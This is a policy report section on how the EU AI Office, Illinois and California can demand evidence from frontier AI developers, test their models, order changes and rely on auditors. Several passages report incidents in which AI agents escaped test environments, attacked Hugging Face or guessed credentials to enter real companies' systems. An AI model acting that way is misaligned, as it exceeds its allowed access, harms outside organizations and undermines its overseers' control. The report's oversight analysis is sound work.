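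## European Union: demanding the evidence behind an assessment

Unlike DIGIT, the European Commission has an express right to demand the evidence behind the risk assessments it receives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through its AI Office, to require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions, even when it doesn't suspect a breach.

### What arrives without a request

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, which is left to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the EU on 10 July 2025. A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but as the news site Arab48 points out, signing doesn't replace the legal duties.

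Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The Code calls for both documents to be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, so the AI Office sees more than readers of a published system card. The report is due when the provider puts the model on the European market, but a signatory can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later.

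Unlike the California and New York laws, the Code also requires the provider to justify in the model report why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public system card for Mythos 5.2 left unclear what would have crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but the report to the AI Office should at least explain how large a safety margin Anthropic thinks it has.

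In October 2026 the Commission's list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. The first list, from August 2025, also included Amazon, IBM and Cohere. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The Commission says in an FAQ on enforcement that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

A provider outside the Code must show by other means that it meets its duties, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The provider must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. But the Act requires the provider to write technical documentation and hand it over only on request, so the AI Office may have no risk assessment to read until it asks for one.

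Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to a Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

### How an information request works

Article 91 of the Act allows, but does not require, the AI Office to start with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. In its FAQ, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these fall short. The AI Office had been holding such talks for a year before it could compel answers.

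Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act already requires and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". That wording is broad enough to cover the full assessment behind a model report, the raw test results, and probably the internal memos about whether to release the model. A provider could object that a particular question has nothing to do with compliance. Article 91 covers only information, so it doesn't seem to let the Commission make a provider run a test that it skipped.

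The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers can send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

The Commission chooses a deadline for each request. The Act doesn't set a standard one, whereas the EPA normally had 45 days to comment on a draft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, requires the Commission to consider everyone's interests, including how quickly the investigation needs to move. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

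The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The rule against incomplete answers may matter more than the size of the fine. If the Commission asks for all the results of a test, a provider that leaves some out has given an incomplete answer, even if everything it sent is true. In California, leaving out a bad test result is a violation only if the omission makes a statement about catastrophic risk materially misleading.

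Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. An answer a provider gives in 2026 could therefore still lead to a fine in the 2030s.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel has to explain why it needs the information for its work, and the Commission can refuse. Without this option, the experts would have to rely on what developers publish and what the AI Office chooses to share.

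Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, so the provider must hand them over and the Commission must protect them. Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can ask a provider to mark which passages are confidential and justify each one. If the provider doesn't, the Commission can treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs confidentiality, but it must first give the provider a week to object.

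### The letters of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained these powers. According to Mondaq, they fell into two groups.

One group of letters covered safety and security, independent external evaluation, and how providers monitor their models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the AI Office asked what access providers give external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

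The other letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* describes the summary as a public overview of the data used to train a model, including the main data collections. The summary mostly helps copyright holders and contains little information about catastrophic risk. Checking whether a company has published one is a completeness check.

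The number of companies that the AI Office questioned about the safety of their models isn't public. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which suggests that fewer than 30 companies received the safety questions. News reports often combined the two groups, which can give the impression that more than 30 did.

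Accounts also differ on the date of the requests, which Mondaq gives as 29 August and Mätzler as 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had said the requests had already gone out.

The recipients may not have had to reply. By Mätzler's account, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term that already has a meaning in EU law. Where the AI Office supervises AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot, not the models inside them), a company can ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it answers falsely. Only a request by formal decision obliges it to reply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* applied that distinction to the Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that outsiders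 did not know which form they took.

For models, the form of a request doesn't matter, because Article 91 has only one kind and says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't. Both rules appear in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act and marks no change to Article 91. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* also reported Virkkunen as saying that requests for information "will become mandatory" from August 2026. The recipients therefore had to reply, whatever the letter's title suggested. A provider that ignored its letter might still argue in court that the title had misled it, and a judge could take that into account when reviewing a fine.

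### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

At first the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received letters, but it confirmed it had been in contact with both about their models' cybersecurity risks (*More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control.

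Virkkunen confirmed this at a summit in Dublin. She said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to a Euronews report that the blog Bot Mutiny summarized in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained access to three outside organizations. It also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

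The August letters on safety covered the same subjects, so Virkkunen was probably talking about those letters rather than a new round. What she told journalists in Lisbon in November supports this. She said that the companies had answered the first requests, that the AI Office was analyzing the replies, and that on 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

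The November questions were more pointed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and where they had affected the EU. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about risk assessments is the most useful for judging whether those assessments were sound. If a developer had relied on its test environment to contain its agents and they escaped, that assumption was wrong and the assessment should have changed.

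Virkkunen said the AI Office had to ask because the incident reports both companies had filed, as the Act requires, didn't give it an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, which took place during an internal evaluation. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Several lawyers therefore think it doesn't apply, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Hardwareluxx. But a Commission official said that although the rules don't apply during testing, they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

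The official's reading makes sense as policy, but the exemption doesn't obviously end when a test goes wrong. If the Commission tried to fine a company for the attack itself, a court might disagree. The information requests are easier to defend because both companies also sell models in Europe that the Act does cover, and the Commission can reasonably ask whether the same weaknesses affect those. The questions about changed risk assessments and monitoring would be valid even if the lawyers are right about the attack.

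By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that information requests are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow. Uuk describes an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Act's full range of measures. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about evaluation results.

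### What other people can tell the AI Office

The AI Office can check a provider's answer more easily if someone else has described the same events, and it has four formal ways to hear from other people.

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Can it be about a model's risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff | Yes | Yes |
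| Downstream complaint | Companies that build an AI system on someone else's model | No | Yes |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organization | No | No |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, by majority vote | No | Yes, if the panel suspects a specific risk at EU level |

The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for judging assessments because, as in California, the people who ran a test know what the report left out. They can write to a secure inbox in any EU language, follow the progress of their report, and answer the AI Office's questions without giving their names (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*). Anonymity matters because many of these researchers work in the United States. SB 53 protects employees who go to California's Attorney General but doesn't mention the AI Office, so a researcher in San Francisco who reports to Brussels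 may have little other protection.

Even a short tip could be useful, since the AI Office can follow up with an Article 91 request. If an engineer reports that a team dropped the worst results from a test, the AI Office can ask the provider for every run of that test. The request has to state its purpose, but checking compliance with the Act is a sufficient purpose, so the request probably doesn't have to mention the tip.

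Downstream companies have a formal right to complain, but they see much less. A business that builds a customer service tool on a model might notice that the model's safety filters are weaker than the provider claims, but it has no access to the provider's dangerous-capability tests. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* asks complainants for a reasoned explanation of the alleged breach, with evidence where possible, and for their name and contact details. Under those conditions, a business may hesitate to accuse a supplier it relies on. The Commission doesn't have to open proceedings in response to a complaint, but if it does, it must hear the complainant before closing them.

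The public has no formal channel for complaints that a model provider has breached its duties. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain those duties. A watchdog like the Midas Project, which complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in California, would have to send an ordinary letter. It might qualify to complain as a downstream company by putting a small product on the European market, though the AI Office could see that as an abuse of the channel for such companies.

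The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. According to the copy of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, but isn't obliged to, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.

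The alert is the closest thing in EU law to an outside expert body declaring that something is wrong. But the panel works part-time, and a majority of such a large group will probably agree only on fairly clear cases, which are unlikely to include a weak argument in one model's biology assessment. The panel's right to ask for an information request suits such a case better, because the experts only need to explain what they want to see.

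### How far the evidence takes the AI Office

The AI Office can thoroughly check whether a developer's documentation is complete, because signatories give it unredacted documents and it can demand them from other developers.

The AI Office can also check whether a provider follows its own framework much better than the public can, because it can request test logs, dates and the configuration of the filters on the live product and compare them with the framework. It can do this routinely for any provider of a systemic-risk model, whereas California's Attorney General first needs a reason to investigate.

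A soundness check is possible too, if the AI Office asks the right questions. On the Mythos 5.2 biology assessment, it could ask for:

- the instructions and score sheets of the graders who judged the teams' reports
- any document from before the tests that said what score would count as crossing the threshold
- the test data behind the claim that the biology filters were as robust as before

If Anthropic replied that it had never set a score in advance, that would show that the company decided what the numbers meant after seeing them. The technical reports behind the NorthMet draft were useful to the EPA in much the same way.

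But a letter requesting evidence can only obtain what already exists and what the provider is willing to hand over. If the provider tested its model with poor tools, the AI Office would receive a full and honest record of the test and still not know what the model can do. It would then have to test the model itself, which the Act also allows.

Dishonest answers are harder to deal with, because the AI Office can't easily tell whether test results are complete when the provider has the only copy of the evidence. The threat of a fine deters dishonesty only if the provider thinks it could be caught. Article 91 requests go to providers, so outside evaluators such as METR don't have to answer them. But the AI Office can ask the provider for an evaluator's report and for details of how it acted on the recommendations.

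Evidence from other investigations can help the AI Office check a developer's answers. In November it asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been, and it can compare the answer with the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit. Without the lawsuit, it might have had nothing to compare the answer with. If OpenAI's number was much lower, officials would know to ask why, though there may be a good explanation, such as a different definition of an incident.

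However, a developer can only provide evidence it has. If California's account is right, an information request sent to OpenAI before Hugging Face told it about the attack would have produced an honest answer that nothing had happened. Because developers can't report incidents they missed, it is useful for the AI Office to also ask how they would notice one.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to review developers' answers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can read the model reports of a handful of leading developers, but it is less clear whether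 they can check the test data behind each report when a developer replaces its best model after seven weeks. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation.

The public will see little of this work. Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to publish its questions, the answers or its opinion of them, and most of what is known about the 2026 requests comes from Virkkunen's remarks, a spokesman and a lawyer for the recipients. The AI Office could already have concluded from a reply that a developer's assessment was badly reasoned, and the developer's customers and other regulators might not know.

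## European Union: testing the model and ordering changes

If the AI Office can't tell from a developer's documents whether a model is safe, it can test the model itself. The Commission can then tell the developer to make the model safer or take it off the EU market. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state office either power, and the EPA's reviews under Section 309 could not stop a project. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any use of these powers, so the legal texts are the best guide to how they would work.

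### Two reasons to test a model

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risk at EU level.

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but only after it has formally requested information from the provider and received too little in return. Voluntary disclosures don't meet this condition, so when the AI Office found those of OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, it still had to send formal letters before it could test their models for compliance.

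The Act doesn't define "insufficient". An evasive answer would clearly qualify. A complete and honest answer about a badly designed test probably would too, because the AI Office still couldn't tell whether the provider had met its duties. A provider could object that the AI Office should ask more questions before it demands access to the model.

An evaluation to investigate systemic risk can cover only models with systemic risk, but the AI Office can start one without first requesting information or suspecting a breach. Article 92 allows these evaluations "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, so the AI Office could also act on an incident report or a news story. It could even test a model whose provider had followed the Code of Practice in every detail.

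In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board before starting. The Board has no veto, but a member state's government could use the consultation to argue against an evaluation of the country's leading AI company.

Before it asks for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, as it may before an information request.

### What evaluators can get access to

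Article 92 lets the Commission ask for access to a model through an API (the interface customers' software uses to send it requests) or through other technical means, including source code. An API alone would let evaluators test the product much as a customer could, with the developer's filters switched on.

The European Commission's implementing regulation of 20 July 2026 goes much further. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for giving "much-needed legal certainty".

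Under the regulation, the Commission can demand:

- the model's weights and source code
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it

To learn what someone who stole the model could do, evaluators with access to the weights could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for evaluators' access, which matters for tests that need thousands of runs.

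The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions from the logs and train its next model to do well on them.

Evaluators with this access could check Anthropic's claim that the new biology filters on Claude Fable 5.2 are as robust as the old ones. They could send the same dangerous and harmless requests through both sets of filters and count how many of each got through. Repeating the company's test of novel biological weapons would be harder, because it relied partly on specialists, and the provider doesn't have to supply specialists to the AI Office.

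Access to the model also doesn't let evaluators interview the people who built it. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates the AI systems it supervises, such as chatbots. Article 92 contains no similar powers for models. Evaluators could find that a model is better at biology than its developer reported, but be unable to ask the engineers why the developer's test missed it.

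When the Commission requests access to a model, it must give its reasons and set a deadline, as with an information request, and the provider can ask for an extension. The provider can't use trade secrecy as a reason to refuse, but the evaluators must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security.

### Who would run the tests

The AI Office can run an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. The regulation allows the Commission to find them in three ways:

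- It can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list, from which it can pick people later without a new selection.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can hire contractors through the EU's public procurement rules, which would suit specialist work such as a biology test.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier evaluations for the Commission. It only has to consider these facts, so a contract with a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

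This flexibility is probably necessary because few organizations know how to test frontier models, and many of those that do learned by working with developers. METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026, for example, would be a factor if the Commission wanted METR to evaluate any provider's model within the following year. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may drop the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. The provider therefore has little influence over who tests its model, whereas a developer that invites an outside reviewer chooses the reviewer.

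The scientific panel is the most obvious source of experts. Its members, mostly academics, are appointed for renewable 24-month terms, and no more than three come from any one country, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. They serve in a personal capacity and have signed confidentiality declarations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which also includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

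The scientific panel's members took up their posts in June 2026. On 9 October they held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, on how well people can still monitor models, and on AI that improves itself. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. At their meeting on 23 November they were still deciding the scope of their first projects, which concern evaluations and several kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

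### Preparations and first steps

According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarizes a report by the German news site Heise, the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. The environments need to be secure because the AI Office could cause an incident itself. Punto Informatico reported that in October Virkkunen listed independent evaluation organizations, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among those that had lost control of AI agents.

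Virkkunen said that models have become so advanced that assessing them takes time and a very high level of expertise, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She also said that the AI Office had sent safety questions to about ten companies, including some from China, along with guidance on how external evaluations should work. Testing ten companies once would be manageable, but testing every new model they release would be much harder.

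The AI Office has a scientific panel and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, which suggests that it is preparing for evaluations but doesn't show that one has begun. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions its first enforcement actions and the information requests but no evaluation. The AI Office could be running one quietly, since the rules don't require an announcement. It could also be testing released models without using Article 92, because anyone can buy access to them.

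### What the Commission can order

The Commission's power to order changes comes from Article 93 of the Act, and its power to fine model providers from Article 101. Article 93 speaks of "requests", which makes them sound optional, but a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one can receive a fine. In the Act's 2024 text, the Commission has these options:

| What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
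|---|---|
| Request steps to comply with the Act | When necessary and appropriate, for the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation |
| Request measures to reduce a risk | When an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level |
| Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |
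| Make a provider's commitments binding | When the provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during talks, to reduce the risk |
| Impose a fine | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores an Article 93 request |

Restricting a model means limiting its availability in the EU, withdrawing it means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means getting back copies that customers already have. A recall would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can collect all the copies. Most leading commercial models run on the provider's own servers, so the provider can cut off European customers.

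The power to request compliance, in the first row of the table, doesn't mention Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods and assess their systemic risks. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission can order a provider to redo a poor risk assessment. The EPA asked for roughly that when it rated a draft impact statement inadequate. It could make that request for any draft but couldn't enforce it.

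The Commission could probably get around the gap. Article 53 requires a provider's technical documentation to cover how it tested the model and the results, so the Commission could demand better documentation. It could also raise the weak tests in talks with the provider, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55 itself. A fine for poor science would be a bold first case, though, because the Commission would have to prove that the tests fell short of the state of the art, and experts disagree about what that is.

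Binding commitments would probably suit such a case better. For example, a provider might agree to keep a biology filter in place until an outside team had repeated its tests. If the provider broke the promise, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed. The EPA had no comparable power over the promises in final statements.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures and the Commission wrote the regulation to set out procedures. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*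 described the draft as a "procedural engine" that created no new substantive obligations. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so the regulation only lets it use that power sooner.

Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act doesn't make such a warning a ground for a ban, but the Commission could use it as evidence.

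### Fines and the courts

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million.

A provider that expected a terrible result would be unwise to refuse an evaluation, even though the maximum fine is the same for refusing as for failing. The Commission could probably treat the refusal as a reason to restrict the model under Article 93, which doesn't expressly require an evaluation first.

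The provider can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and ask to see the Commission's file. It gets redacted copies of the documents that the findings mention. A few outside lawyers and technical experts named by the provider can usually see the unredacted documents on the file, as long as they don't share them with the provider. They can't see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel. These limits protect others who gave evidence, such as a business customer that complained about the model.

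The provider can then go to the EU's courts. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over the fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For an order to hand over weights or withdraw a model, the court reviews only whether the decision was lawful, and EU judges usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions. Suing doesn't automatically suspend an order, so a provider that wanted to keep selling its model during the case would have to ask the court to suspend the order.

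No case has tested any of this yet. The first case would probably decide how much evidence the Commission needs before it can overrule a developer's view of its model.

### No duty to test and no published verdict

The AI Office may evaluate a model but doesn't have to, so a developer can release a model with systemic risk without the Office ever testing it. The Act also doesn't require developers to wait for the Office's evaluation before releasing a model. The EPA's 2023 policy, by contrast, was to comment on every draft while the lead agency could still change the project.

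The AI Office is small, so it makes sense for it to choose which models to test, and an evaluation prompted by an incident or a whistleblower is more likely to find something than a routine one. But the office will mostly test models it already suspects of having a problem, so a weak assessment that attracts no attention could go unchallenged for as long as the model is in use.

The public may also never learn the outcome, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the AI Office to publish the results of an evaluation or to grade the developer's assessment. A Commission fine on a provider would probably become public, since the regulation provides for companies to mark the business secrets in a Commission decision. Mondaq expects the authorities to publicize some corrective measures too.

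A good result might stay secret, and customers could not then tell a model that the AI Office had tested and found acceptable from one it had never examined. The EPA's mildest grade, LO, gave readers little information about a statement's quality, but it did show that the agency had reviewed the statement.

### Models that stay inside the company

It is also unclear whether the AI Office can test a model that the developer hasn't put on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

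Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), reads this together with two other definitions. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Together, these suggest that the developer of an unreleased model isn't yet its provider, so the duties to test the model, document it and report incidents may not have started. Zhang thinks the drafters had a finished, static model in mind. In practice, developers usually keep training existing models instead of starting from scratch, so a model still "in development" can already be as capable as a finished product.

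Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues instead that the Act can cover models that a company never releases. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, gives that view some support. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and that don't affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products might not qualify. But a recital only helps judges interpret the Act and can't override its definitions.

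The summer's incidents made the question urgent, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of those rules. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google also disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it treated as within the test's scope.

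The Commission's answer so far is the official's statement that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If that is right, the AI Office could investigate the model behind an attack like the one on Hugging Face only after the developer's safeguards had failed. It could not have demanded to test that model a month earlier, though it could still test the company's released models for similar weaknesses.

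The official was talking about testing, which leaves out the more common case of a model that a company's staff use in their daily work. California and New York clearly cover that case, because both require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, although neither state's filing office can test the model. The EU can test models but may have to wait until they are on sale. But Zhang mentions a report by the news site Euractiv that AI labs' internal models could soon come under the EU's safety rules.

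### Evaluators inside the developer

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, which could fill part of this gap. In an embedded evaluation, qualified evaluators from outside the company work for an extended period with access much like an employee's. They can see the company's internal models, systems and documents and talk to its staff, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

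Embedding evaluators would go beyond an Article 92 evaluation, which starts with a formal request about one model and includes no express right to question staff. An embedded evaluator could watch a test as it ran, ask an engineer about a dropped result and see how the company used a model before release. Most of the problems in California's complaint against OpenAI, such as missed warning signs and safeguards the company left out during testing, are easier to notice from inside.

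The AI Office has not proposed to make embedded evaluations compulsory, and it isn't clear that the Act would let it. For now it is collecting proposals, especially from people who have done such work, and will circulate a combined document before the workshop. Its questions show how much is still undecided:

- **Access:** whether evaluators should see training data, logs of internal use and incident records, and whether developers should warn them before using new training methods
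- **Duration:** whether evaluators should stay permanently, for a fixed term or return at intervals
- **Independence:** whether evaluators should rotate, and whether they should have to wait before taking certain jobs
- **Publication:** on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing parts affect its conclusions

The question about redactions would help readers most, because they need to know whether the missing passages would have changed the verdict.

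The AI Office also asks whether evaluators should have public qualification tiers, and whether a regulator such as itself could grade them. It may therefore have a public rating scale for evaluators before it has one for the assessments they check. That could still help customers who can't judge a biology test, because they could see how well qualified the tester was. But even a highly rated evaluator can report only on what the developer shows them, unless the AI Office also follows its questions about access with rules.

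## Independent auditors as the judge

Embedded evaluators would depend on the developer to give them access, but Illinois will require the biggest developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

An auditor goes through a company's records to see whether it followed a set of rules, which is mostly a consistency check. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example by trying to get weapons advice past its filters, and so produces new evidence for a soundness check. The developer usually chooses and pays both.

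### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It repeats most of California's definitions and documents, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it unique among the state laws in requiring an independent audit. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Developers must begin registering with the state at the start of 2027, which The Paypers mistakenly gave as the start date for the audits.

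The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice, and a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Frontier AI safety also has no standards as well established as those for auditing financial statements, so the first auditors will largely decide for themselves what a proper audit involves.

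The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which repeats California's duties on safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported them all.

SB 315 therefore mainly calls for checks of completeness and consistency. The law firm Akerman also read the bill as a way to find out whether developers follow their stated protocols. For Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.2, an auditor could compare the company's records with the system card, but wouldn't have to decide whether a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring.

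Section 10 also repeats California's ban on materially misleading statements, with the same good-faith exception. This gives auditors a little room to check whether a risk assessment is sound. An auditor must consider every year whether the developer made any such statements, whereas California's Attorney General needs a reason to investigate first.

The audit could help most in disputes about what a framework means. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the public had only the interpretations of the company and its critics. An auditor in Illinois would have to decide what the framework required and publish a view.

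The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. The auditor's report must then cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw
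- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself. The act lets it keep the permitted redactions even if the two offices ask for access to the report, so the offices would probably need a subpoena to see the redacted parts.

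Under SB 315, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but breaking its own framework carries the same penalties, so a critical report could give the Attorney General initial evidence for a case. That risk gives the developer a good reason to look for a lenient auditor.

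Audit results will take a while. The Illinois act's duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an audit early that year would have little to examine. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### California: rules for auditors whom nobody has to hire

California started by regulating auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

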